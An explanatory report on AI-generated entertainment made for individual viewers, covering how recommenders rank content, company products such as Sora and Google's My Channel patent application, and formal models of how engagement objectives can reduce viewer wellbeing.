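# Engagement and wellbeing in AI entertainment generated for one viewer

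## From recommending videos to making them for one person

For about two decades, streaming services and social media platforms have used recommender systems to decide what to show each person. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each item in a fixed catalogue of existing films, clips, songs or posts, and ranks the items accordingly. Generative models, which produce text, images, sound and video on request, allow a service to make a new item for one person, using information about that person. This report calls that bespoke generation. A viewer's reactions can then shape what happens in a story as well as which story comes next.

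Much therefore depends on the objective, the quantity that a developer trains or tunes the system to maximise. A recommender with a badly chosen objective can only pick among videos that other people made for their own reasons, whereas a generator can make new videos to fit that objective.

### How a recommender works

Platforms keep the details of their algorithms private, but the general design is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it, drawing on company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes prohibited material from all the items the platform could show. A fast, rough model then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model scores each of these, and the platform sorts them by score. A last step adjusts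 the list as a whole, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

To score a candidate, the platform's models estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it, and how long the user will look at it (the dwell time). A formula combines the estimates into one number. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of recommenders, gives a simplified version, in which Pr stands for probability:

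Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Two invented clips show how the weights affect ranking. The first has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, an expected dwell time of 0.5 minutes and a 5% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.86. The second is more provocative, with a 10% chance of a like, 10% of a comment and 5% of a share, an expected dwell time of 0.8 minutes and a 30% chance of being clickbait. It scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 3.2 − 3 = 1.1 and ranks lower. Without the clickbait penalty, it would rank higher, with 4.1 against 2.36, even though the predictions would be the same. Staff can set the weights by hand, or an algorithm can search for the weights that most improve an overriding measure such as retention, the share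 of users who keep coming back.

The first four terms of the formula measure engagement, which means observable use such as watch time, clicks, likes, messages sent and return visits. "Optimising for engagement" means giving weight to such terms. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform relies on engagement terms alone, as the three penalties illustrate.

After the user responds to the list, the platform trains its models on the new data. It has to retrain them often because their predictions become outdated, as Chris Meserole explains in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* The result is a feedback loop, in which the models are trained on behavior that their own recommendations have changed.

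However much it learns, a recommender can only return something that already exists. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, write the choice as

î = argmax f(u, i), for i in I

which means the item i with the highest predicted score f for user u, out of the candidate set I. That set can be enormous. Tencent's engineers, in *TGR* (2026), report pools of tens to hundreds of millions of items for the company's news, video, music and web-novel services. But if nobody has made the story that would suit a viewer best, the system returns the nearest thing to it. The pipeline also loses suitable items along the way, since the ranking stage can only reorder what earlier stages kept, a weakness that *UniSGR* (2026) sets out to repair.

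The phrase "generative recommendation" can mislead because it can refer to systems that choose existing items rather than make new ones. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which developers give each catalogue item a short code that reflects its content, and the model generates the code of the item to show next. In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's engineers likewise restrict their language-model ranker to titles in the Netflix catalogue.

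### One evening, three degrees of personalisation

A service can choose an existing video for a viewer, alter one, or generate a new one. Dana, a hypothetical viewer, gets home at nine, likes slow crime dramas, has a favourite actor and needs to be asleep by eleven.

If the service only recommends existing videos, Dana sees a row of crime dramas and starts a fifty-minute episode that is the same for everyone who watches it. Netflix's AI Discover works this way. It recommends titles by mood, interests and available time, according to Tamanini in *Netflix introduces AI Discover to help with content discovery*.

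The service can also change how it presents an episode without changing the episode itself. The poster shows Dana's favourite actor, the trailer opens on an interrogation, and the advert borrows the look of the show. Netflix keeps a stock of artworks for each title, in five formats, and *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how the company matches them to members. A member who has responded to images of one performer will tend to get images of that performer for new titles too. Slides from QCon (2018), a software conference, explain the learning method, which engineers call a contextual bandit. The system registers the context (the member, the device, the page), shows one image, and receives a number that reflects the response. It sometimes shows an image at random to gather evidence about images it would otherwise rarely show. Netflix has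 also tested AI-generated adverts that match the look of the surrounding show, according to PYMNTS's *AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One*.

With whole generation, the service makes an episode only once Dana sits down to watch. It writes and renders a murder mystery set in a fishing port, paced like the shows she usually finishes, with a detective whose face resembles ones that have held her attention before. When she reaches for her phone twenty minutes in, the service makes the next scene louder and starts it sooner. At ten to eleven, the service's objective determines whether it solves the murder and lets her stop for the night or adds a second murder.

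Since July 2026, people who build islands in the game Fortnite have been able to add characters that improvise their lines for each player, PYMNTS reported, so a human-designed world can contain dialogue that no other player will hear. The startup Kaon AI goes further by generating a separate story world for each viewer in real time. Its chief executive, Jay Dang, told PYMNTS that if a user's perfect piece of content "was never made", an algorithm cannot help them.

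### Early statements of the idea

Games researchers reached this idea well before the current video models. *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2011) introduced a framework in which software creates levels or other game content to suit a model of the player's experience. In *Entertainment v culture* (2020), the computer scientist Jon McCormack described an evening much like Dana's. A subscriber picks a film's genre, director, running time and cast, waits five minutes and watches the result. The subscriber enjoys these films but feels "somehow unfulfilled". McCormack thought production cost was the main obstacle, and that cheap generation would allow "7.6 billion individual blockbusters".

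Two years later Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive, posted a five-step history of media attention, which the business newsletter Stratechery reproduced. In his account, attention moves from celebrity magazines to friends' posts, then to professional influencers, then to algorithmically chosen clips from anyone, and finally to "pure-AI content."

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed a system for generating content for individual users in *Generative Recommendation*. One module uses the user's instructions and past clicks to determine whether to generate anything. An editor module alters existing items, for example by restyling a clip, and a creator module makes new ones. The output goes straight to the user or joins the catalogue, where it competes with human work. In trials on short videos, the tools of the time could handle some of these tasks. Guo, Liu and Wen (2023) posed the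 same problem for images in *GEMRec*, asking how to personalise when the supply of items is effectively infinite.

Executives have since adopted the idea. Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview, quoted in Every's *Feasting at the Trough of AI Slop* (2024), that much of what fills social feeds will be AI-generated. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors in May 2026 that the company was moving from personalisation to generation. These remarks are good evidence of what companies intend, but not of how viewers would fare.

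### What generation changes

A generator can adjust plot, pace, faces and endings. For games, the survey *Affective Game Computing* (2023) lists work on fitting rules, difficulty, lighting, camera, levels, narrative and music to a player's emotions. Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in a summary of the 2011 framework, divide the task into four parts. A model predicts the player's experience, and a scoring function uses that model to rate content. A suitable representation makes the content easy to search, and a generator searches for the content that scores best. They add that the designer must first decide what to optimise, such as entertainment, challenge or frustration. The framework works equally well for any of these goals.

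The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects this kind of optimisation to be far more powerful than ranking. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes a passage in which he calls the present system, where human creators learn what people like and algorithms rank the results, a very poor optimiser. A neural network generates videos through a differentiable process, so developers can calculate how a small change to the network's parameters would change a score, make the change that raises the score, and repeat. The score could be engagement, advert clicks or the dilation of the viewer's pupils. Karpathy suspects that repeatedly rewriting prompts, without changing the parameters, might already be enough.

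Nobody can calculate such a gradient through a living viewer, so the argument depends on a substitute. Developers can let the system learn by trial and error from real responses, which takes many viewers and many attempts. Or they can train a reward model to predict a score for each output and use those scores to steer the generator. Developers of recommenders already use both kinds of signal, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026). A reward model helps only to the extent that its predictions hold for videos unlike those it was trained on. Karpathy's claim about the mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect in practice still has to be tested.

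A generator can also revise an item while the viewer is watching it. A recommender acts between items, when the viewer has a moment to stop, although autoplay has shortened that moment. Yannakakis and Togelius want adaptation in games to be fast and "not necessarily noticeable", which makes sense for a player who wants to stay immersed. But Dana may never learn that the story sped up when she looked away, so she can hardly object to the change.

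No one else sees what Dana saw, so a friend cannot warn her about the second half, a critic cannot review it, and other viewers cannot rate it. Outside scrutiny is also harder. Personalised feeds already make overall trends hard to discern, and Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* recommends that platforms publish information on their most viewed and most engaging content. Such a list would be useless for items generated for one person, since each has only one viewer. Moderation is harder too. Thorburn and colleagues note that a platform typically filters an item once for all its users, whereas each generated item needs its own check. Wang and colleagues propose checks for bias, privacy, safety, accuracy and legality, along with watermarks. They also suggest that a service might delete generated items after viewing to prevent misuse, but this would leave researchers and regulators with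 nothing to examine unless the service kept a protected copy.

### What stays the same, and why entertainment is a hard case

The evidence about the viewer changes much less. Wang and colleagues expected click-through rate, dwell time and retention to remain measures of satisfaction with generated items. They also expected viewers to give instructions in ordinary language, including what they dislike, which is an improvement over clicks. But an instruction Dana gives at nine records what she wants then, and she may judge the evening differently afterwards.

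Other signals also have drawbacks. Yannakakis and Togelius found that asking players about their experience can produce very accurate models, but questions interrupt play, and memory and self-deception distort the answers. Sensors for heart rate or skin conductance are intrusive. Behaviour during play is the cheapest and least intrusive signal, but it gives only a coarse picture of what the player feels. A company that wants data on millions of people every evening has an obvious reason to prefer it.

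Clicks and minutes are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. If the aim is to serve the viewer, that quantity is wellbeing, or how well a person's life goes in feeling, functioning and the person's own judgement. In entertainment, engagement and wellbeing overlap a good deal. Pleasure is a legitimate aim and watching takes time, so a service that pleases Dana more may well get more of her minutes. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the 2022 account of the pipeline, defends engagement on roughly these grounds in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press). Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that ranking by engagement often makes the product better.

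Watch time also accumulates on evenings that people regret. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Dana may have a first-order desire for another episode and a second-order desire not to want it. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because the behaviour they learn from contains too little information about those desires.

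However, people's stated preferences, meaning what they say they want or value when asked, may not be a better guide than what they do. Facebook's users protested when the company launched its News Feed and then used it heavily, and Stratechery treats this as a case where behaviour was the better guide. Lessin similarly argues that people avoid clicking on crass videos they would enjoy because they dislike seeing themselves as someone who clicks on such things. Stated preferences can thus reflect vanity as well as judgement. Heavy use of News Feed, however, does not show whether people were better off.

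Suppose that Dana watches until half past midnight. It may have been the best night of a hard week, or she may regret staying up when her alarm goes off at six. The log shows three and a half hours of viewing either way, and a system that makes its own content can supply more evenings of either kind. What objective should such a system have, and what evidence is relevant to that choice?

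## What companies have built, promised and withdrawn

Companies have said much more about what their AI entertainment products are for than about what their systems maximise. Their public record up to December 2026 consists of launch posts, interviews, a patent application and press reports. It shows less entertainment generated for individual viewers than the publicity suggests. The two best-known AI video products, OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes, both offered viewers clips from a shared pool.

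### What OpenAI promised for Sora

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025 to invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada. A user typed a description and received a short video with sound. Users could also record themselves once and then put their own face and voice, or those of a friend who agreed, into any scene. They could post the videos to a feed, where other people watched them, liked them and made their own versions, called remixes.

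In OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here*, the Sora team listed doomscrolling, addiction and isolation among its concerns and wrote: "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed". The team said it had designed the app to maximise creation instead. By default, the feed would favour people the user followed or interacted with, and videos that the model predicted would inspire the user to make something. Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted to see. The app would periodically poll them on their wellbeing and offer them the option to adjust the feed. Teenagers would have a default daily limit on videos, which their parents could override.

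Maximising creation is an objective, while a daily limit is a constraint that applies whatever the ranking model predicts. OpenAI described a smaller role for the polls, which prompted an offer of different settings. The team did not say the answers would train the ranking model.

OpenAI gave more detail in *The Sora feed philosophy*, a page dated 3 February 2026. The ranking could draw on a user's posts, likes, comments and remixes, their ChatGPT history unless they switched that off, and each video's views, likes, comments and remixes. It could also use an author's follower count and past results. The system used these signals to predict whether a user would like to see a video and "riff off" it.

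Most of those signals measure engagement. In the ranking formula from the previous section, OpenAI's promise amounts to a weight of zero on dwell time and a large weight on the probability that the viewer makes something. But the page gives no weights, so an outsider could not tell whether a remix counted for more or less than a view. The listed signals do not include poll answers, although OpenAI offered the list only as examples. At launch the company had called user wellbeing its main goal, but the principles on the February page are creativity, user control, connection with other people, and a balance between safety and freedom. All of these might be good for users, but none is a measure of their wellbeing.

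Sora's feed was therefore a recommender system whose catalogue was filled by its own users with generated clips. The closest Sora came to generating video for one viewer was when a user made a video and kept it private. The user still had to write the request, because the system did not use past behaviour to decide what to make.

### What is known about Sora's use

The Sora team gave its fullest usage figures in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, while new users still needed an invite code. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said that almost everyone who got into the app made a video on the first day. People who came back made one on about 70% of their visits, and about 30% of people posted to the feed. The app was generating almost seven million videos a day.

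Sahai took the numbers as a sign that optimising for creation was working. They show that early users did more than scroll, but people who seek out an invitation to a new app are likely to be keener than those who come later. The 70% also covers only the visits that took place, so it would be the same if nine users in ten had never returned. OpenAI's February page doesn't include a retention rate, which would show how many users came back, or the poll answers, which would provide some evidence about wellbeing.

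Creation also has commercial value. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora who had spent about seven years at Instagram, said in the same interview that creating is the most valuable thing people do on Instagram and that getting them to do it is very hard. A company that cared only about growth might therefore choose the same objective as one that cared about its users.

The team did build in some interruptions. Sahai described casinos designed so that visitors walk in a circle, see no windows and never have to make a decision, and said that Sora should do the opposite. After users had watched several videos of one kind, the app could show a card in the feed suggesting that they make one. For a viewer like Dana, the card would give her back the moment of choice that autoplay removes, though it would prompt her to do more in the app rather than go to bed.

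### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was shutting Sora down, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. The app and website stopped on 26 April. The API, which let other companies' software use the model, was due to stop on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

The reasons given for closing Sora were mostly about computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus, that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and that the research team would keep working on simulation for robotics. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the closure would free resources for the next generation of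 models. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) adds that Sora did not seem to earn enough to justify the computing power it used, and that industry sources thought it had fallen behind rival video models.

Demand for Sora had also weakened. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which found that new downloads fell by 32% from November to December 2025, even though most apps do well in December. *OpenAI Kills Sora After Six Months*, from the less established site Intelligibberish, put monthly downloads at 3.3 million in November and about 1.1 million in February. Downloads do not show how many existing users stayed. The only figure for that is a third-hand one from Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, which attributes to CNN a report that daily active users fell by 34%.

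Sora was expensive, faced strong competitors and was losing its novelty, all in the same few months, so its closure does not show that people reject a feed that isn't designed to maximize the time they spend on it. The closure also doesn't show that such a feed is good for people. Testing that would require a holdout group, which is a set of users whom the company keeps on another version of the product for months and compares with everyone else. Sora was open to the public for less than seven months. Later researchers may have little data to study, because OpenAI permanently deletes users' data after the export deadlines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two stage Sora shutdown*.

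The closure also ended a plan to bring generated video to Disney+. In December 2025 Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let Disney+ subscribers make fan videos with its characters. The deal excluded actors' faces and voices, and a joint committee was to check users' videos against Disney's brand rules, PYMNTS reported. Disney withdrew before any money was paid. The published safeguards covered what the characters could do on screen, which would have protected Disney's brands and perhaps younger viewers, but they did not address how much anyone watched.

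### Google's application for "My Channel"

Google has applied to patent a feature much closer to Dana's evening. The feature, My Channel, would generate a line-up of programmes for one person. Google filed the application, "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User", on 13 May 2025, and the US patent office published it on 19 November 2026.

Chowdhury's *Google wants to turn you into the star* (2026) lists the system's inputs, which include the genres and titles a viewer watches, how much time the viewer spends on them, and the viewer's age group, location and device language. One drawing shows "John's Channel", with a crime comedy, a romantic comedy, a science-fiction adventure and an action thriller. The system could make videos on request or on a weekly or monthly schedule. Slashdot's *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026) reproduces a sample prompt that the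 news site 404 Media published. The prompt contains the viewer's details, with preferences ranked from stronger to weaker, and an instruction to make the viewer the protagonist.

Ion (2026) points out in *Google’s bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star* that starring in the show is optional. The system would take the viewer's face from photos or videos, and could take the voice from commands the viewer had spoken to the television, which a server would store. Google also mentions possible controls over what the system collects and how it uses the data. Ion objects that talking to a remote control and agreeing to have one's voice recreated for a fictional character are separate decisions. In another of Google's examples, a cricket fan who often watches one player gets a video in which the fan meets that player or cheers for India from the stands.

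My Channel would carry adverts, which a component that Google calls an "advertising stitcher" would insert into each video before delivery. 404 Media describes the adverts as customised too.

It is less clear how far the viewer's reactions would shape later programmes. Time spent watching is one of the inputs, so if the system counted its own videos in the watch history, each evening's viewing would influence the next evening's programmes. Barmack (2026), in *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing*, reports that the system would adjust what people see according to their behaviour, and quotes the filing's example of a user who watches different kinds of film on different nights. The system can do this by changing only the prompt. The press accounts of the filing do not describe training the generator itself on viewers' reactions. In the same column, Barmack speculates about a service that keeps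 producing variations until it finds the combination that makes a viewer stay, but this is not part of Google's design.

A patent application is a request for the exclusive right to an invention. Google's application shows that its staff had worked out a design by May 2025 and that the company thought it worth the cost of filing, but not that Google has built the system or intends to. The patent office normally publishes applications about eighteen months after filing, so the publication date is not evidence of the company's current plans. *Google Patented a 24/7 A.I. Video Stream* (Heer, 2026) notes that more than 300 of Google's patents were published in 2026, and that companies file for reasons ranging from protecting an idea to helping employees earn bonuses. Google has announced no plan to launch My Channel, according to *Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel* (Fike, 2026).

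A patent examiner has issued a final rejection, but Google still has until March to amend the application or appeal. Barmack reports that the examiner found Google had merely combined ideas from earlier patents on AI-customised video, personalised recommendation and advert insertion. The rejection would not prevent Google or anyone else from building such a channel. The patent office has already granted at least one comparable patent, US 12621539 B2, for a system that can generate video from a user's profile and advertising campaign data.

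Google's products already include some parts of AI entertainment generated for one viewer. Google's product announcement says Google TV can alter a family photo on request, and PPC Land's *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts at Google I/O* reports that people can make avatars of themselves for YouTube's short videos. YouTube also lets viewers describe in words the feed they want, but it fills that feed with existing videos. Google's help page for this feature, *Create & manage your custom feed on YouTube Home*, says the company is monitoring the effect on "views, watch time, and revenue". Companies rarely name the outcomes they watch when they give viewers more control, and Google's list does not include the viewer's own later judgement.

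### Other products

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app, a few days before Sora. Like Sora, it recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with, according to O'Brien (2025) in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. Vibes personalised the choice of clip, so two people with similar habits could see the same one.

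Kaon AI, with its separate story world for each viewer, has the strongest claim to bespoke generation. PYMNTS reported that it has raised $60 million in its Series B, a funding round for growing companies past the start-up stage. The company does not say in its pitch what its system maximises once it can make any story, and the funding is not evidence about viewers.

Fortnite also has characters that improvise dialogue for each player. The feature, called conversations, left experimental testing on 30 July 2026. It replaces scripted dialogue trees, in which every player chooses among the same lines. An island's designer writes a short description of each character and still decides what the game is about, so the generator's objective matters less than it would in a story without an author.

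Character.AI, an app in which people talk with AI characters, has moved from chat towards entertainment. In *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), the Character.AI team mentions Books, Comics and Series, the last a set of very short dramas. Studios make these dramas, so they are ordinary catalogue items, while each chat exists for only one user. In the same post, dated 18 September 2026, the team announced that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was leaving to become Disney's chief technology officer, and that it expected members of the technical team to follow. The app remained online. Disney, which had lost its partnership with OpenAI six months earlier, was thus hiring people who had run a product of this kind. The team describes its goal as new ways for users to interact with characters, stories and communities, which is too general to show how the system scores a reply.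 Outside audits of companion apps, which a later section covers, provide better evidence on that.

Spotify's plans are at an earlier stage. According to PYMNTS, the company is building what it calls a Large Taste Model, trained on 3.4 trillion signals a day from people's listening to music, podcasts and audiobooks, and wants to use it to generate audio and remixes for individuals. Recommenders already use the same behavioural signals.

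### How income and costs pull on the objective

In its launch post, OpenAI attributed many problems with other apps to ways of making money that conflict with users' wellbeing. Dimson, who worked on Instagram's early ranking system, described a similar conflict there. Instagram originally showed the newest posts first, so an account that posted twenty times a day could bury a friend's single photo. Ranking was meant to solve this, and Dimson said early tests showed that people saw more of those they cared about and even posted more themselves. Later the feed opened up to strangers' posts, pressure from advertising grew, and the company had an incentive to optimise for "blind consumption". Dimson gave no figures and has an interest in defending the original design. Still, the account is a useful warning that an objective can change long after launch without users noticing a difference on any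 given day.

For a service that depends on advertising, the incentive is simple. If each minute of viewing brings in a cents from adverts and costs c cents to supply, then m minutes earn

profit = (a − c) × m

An existing video costs almost nothing to show again, so c is close to zero and every extra minute of viewing is profitable. A generated video costs more because the service has to make it first.

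Sora's costs give a rough idea of the difference. According to Machine Herald, Forbes estimated that Sora cost about $15 million a day to run, and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, had called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025. With Sahai's figure of seven million videos a day, that is about two dollars a video, though both numbers are approximate and may not refer to the same weeks. If a clip lasts ten seconds, a fifty-minute episode for Dana would have cost around $600 at that rate. In a shared feed, the cost of a clip can be spread over everyone who watches it, so a two-dollar clip with 10,000 viewers costs a fiftieth of a cent per viewer. This helps to explain why the large companies began with shared feeds. It also means that OpenAI's objective of encouraging people to create was expensive, because generating new videos adds to the computing bill much faster than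 showing people what others have already made.

Cheaper generation would reverse the incentive. Suppose adverts bring in 30 cents for every hour Dana watches. If an hour of generated drama costs a dollar, the service loses 70 cents on each extra hour, so at ten to eleven it has a financial reason to solve the murder and let her go. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the service gains 20 cents an hour and has a financial reason to add the second murder and keep her watching. Cost now gives the service a real reason to limit viewing, but that reason has nothing to do with Dana's wellbeing and would disappear as the technology improved.

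A subscription creates a different incentive. Dana pays the same, say $15 a month, however much she watches. If generating video costs a dollar an hour, the service starts to lose money on her after fifteen hours, so it profits most from subscribers who keep paying and seldom watch. At 10 cents an hour, her viewing hardly affects its profit, which depends mainly on whether she renews. Renewal is a better proxy for wellbeing than minutes watched, because people can decide each month whether the service is worth it. But people also renew out of habit or to find out how a story ends, and a generator can keep postponing the ending.

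Many companies combine subscriptions with advertising. Netflix planned to extend its AI-generated adverts, which brands including DoorDash and Target have tested, to all its regions with advertising by the end of 2026. It is also testing whether to vary the number of adverts according to each member's viewing, PYMNTS reported. On a plan with adverts, the service earns both when Dana renews and when she spends more time watching, and it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

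OpenAI had proposed a third source of income for Sora, charging users for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing power. Charging for each video covers its cost and gives the company no reason to prolong viewing. But the company still earns more by making people want another video, and someone who pays for the twentieth clip of the night is not necessarily better off than someone who watches it for free.

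## What theory predicts about an engagement objective

Even a company with no financial reason to encourage longer viewing would have to infer which videos its viewers were glad to have watched mainly from their behavior, and people sometimes keep watching when they would rather stop. Theorists have worked out what an engagement objective does to such viewers, how the effect changes when a system can choose among far more candidate videos, and what happens when the system can alter the viewer's tastes. Their arguments apply even to a company that means well, but some of their assumptions fit generated entertainment better than others.

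### Viewers who watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. In the paper's analogy, the platform is like a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

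Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as what the user actually wants. The user watches a stream of items, which three numbers describe:

- The value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective side while that side still wants to watch.
- The span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective side wants another one.
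- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next item without making a decision.

The user could also spend the time on something else. To keep the formulas short, let 1 be the worth of whatever the user would otherwise do during one item. The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − 1 from each. After that the user would like to stop, but carries on until an item fails to hook the impulsive side, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items bring the reflective side nothing and cost it 1 each. On average, then,

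session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

session value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the session value would be negative, the reflective side never opens the app.

Suppose Dana uses an app of short clips with v = 2 and q = 0.8. She wants five clips and gains 5 from them. The table shows what happens as the clips' moreishness increases and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Clips beyond what she wanted | Value to Dana |
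|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops opening the app) | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only the number of clips watched, which doubles from five to ten and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from them and is about to quit. This may be why some of an app's heaviest users suddenly delete it.

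Better clips can produce the same viewing log. If the company keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.875, Dana watches eight clips and gains 8. At p = 0.75 she also watched eight clips, but gained only 2. In an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product, the two changes would look equally successful.

Moreishness can be good for the viewer, since gripping scenes are often good scenes. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so v = 2 + 0.8p. Dana is then best off at p = 0.5, where she watches six clips and gains 6, more than she gained from clips with no grip. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where she watches 13.6 clips on average and gains nothing. A company that aimed for longer sessions would help her at first and then harm her, and it could not tell from session length when the harm began.

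Engagement can also be misleading when content isn't moreish. A platform may favour items that hold the reflective side's interest for longer but are each worth less, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. A comparable crime drama would take six episodes to reach an ending that viewers wanted after three. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

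They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every clip's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible session averages five clips, then by their formula maximising engagement gives the user at most about 0.6 less value than that session.

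A platform that mixes content from a catalogue, such as sports highlights and science videos, can reach only averages of the sources' values, spans and moreishness. A generator can make items outside that range, with more value or more moreishness than anything in the catalogue. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that imagining a party host who could bioengineer chips to maximise consumption would stretch their metaphor. That comparison fits a video generator trained on viewers' reactions much more closely.

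The assumption that fits generated stories worst is that items are independent and come from the same distribution throughout the session. Each scene depends on the one before it, and a generator that detects Dana reaching for her phone can change the next scene just when she would otherwise decide to stop. If it raised p to 0.8 from then on, she would watch four extra scenes on average, even if the evening had been undemanding until then. The original formulas would understate the problem because they use a single p for the whole session.

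### Leaving, switching and choosing

Users who tire of a service can leave, which limits the harm. In the model, they leave when a session is no longer worth their time, so the value they get cannot stay below zero for long. But if the platform can vary only moreishness, maximizing engagement still brings that value to zero.

Competition can raise that minimum. Suppose a rival offers Dana sessions worth 3. She will open the first app only if its sessions are worth at least as much, so it can add at most two unwanted clips, down from five. This protects her only if she can predict how an evening with each app will go, as the model assumes. That is harder when each app makes something different every night and no reviewer has seen it. An app's clips can also reach her before she has made any choice, for instance when a friend sends her one in a message.

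A company could try to account for users leaving by maximising retention. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes that attempts to optimise recommenders for long-term value mostly do this, using retention or sustained engagement as a proxy for satisfaction. In Dana's case, a company tracking retention would see a problem at p = 0.9, when she quits, but not at p = 0.75, when she still comes back despite having lost more than half the value of her session.

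Perhaps users can steer the system by ignoring what they don't want it to learn. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side determines for how long. The user can influence what the algorithm offers later, but only by giving up something now, so the result depends on how heavily the user discounts the future. For example, Dana would have to turn down an episode she wants tonight to get better ones next month.

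An economist might object that this gives people's choices too little weight, and personalisation does seem to help people get what they choose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a uniform bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. Economists usually infer it from choices, so it tends to count an impulsive purchase as a gain. The same paper cites a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits the gap between what tempts users and what is good for them.

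The two-sided model suggests giving some choices more weight than others. Dana's reflective side decides to open the app at nine, which is good evidence that she expects to enjoy the evening. Her failure to close the app after the seventh clip is much weaker evidence. A log contains one decision to open the app and many failures to close it, so a system that weights them equally in training learns mostly from choices she made with little reflection. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural data in general over-represents fast, emotional responses.

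### Choosing the best of a million

A generator can produce many versions of a scene and show the viewer the one with the highest predicted engagement. A simple example shows when generating more versions helps the viewer and when it harms them.

Suppose that each candidate has a value V, the good it would do the viewer, and a temptation T, its power to hold the viewer regardless of value. Across candidates, V and T vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system chooses the candidate with the greatest pull:

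P = V + T

The viewer's welfare is

W = V − cT

where c is the harm that each unit of temptation does. If c is 0, temptation is harmless. If c is 1, one unit of temptation cancels out one unit of value.

V and T have the same distribution and count equally towards the pull, so on average each makes up half of it. A candidate with pull P therefore has an expected value of P/2 and an expected temptation of P/2, which gives

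expected W, given P = P/2 − cP/2 = (1 − c)P/2

The standard deviation of P is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 candidates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is a pull of about 3.5. The best of a million is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is a pull of about 6.9. A candidate chosen at random has an expected welfare of 0.

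| Harm per unit of temptation (c) | Expected welfare, best of 100 | Expected welfare, best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −3.4 |

More search helps the viewer if c is below 1 and harms them if c is above 1, even though the objective and the software are the same in both cases.

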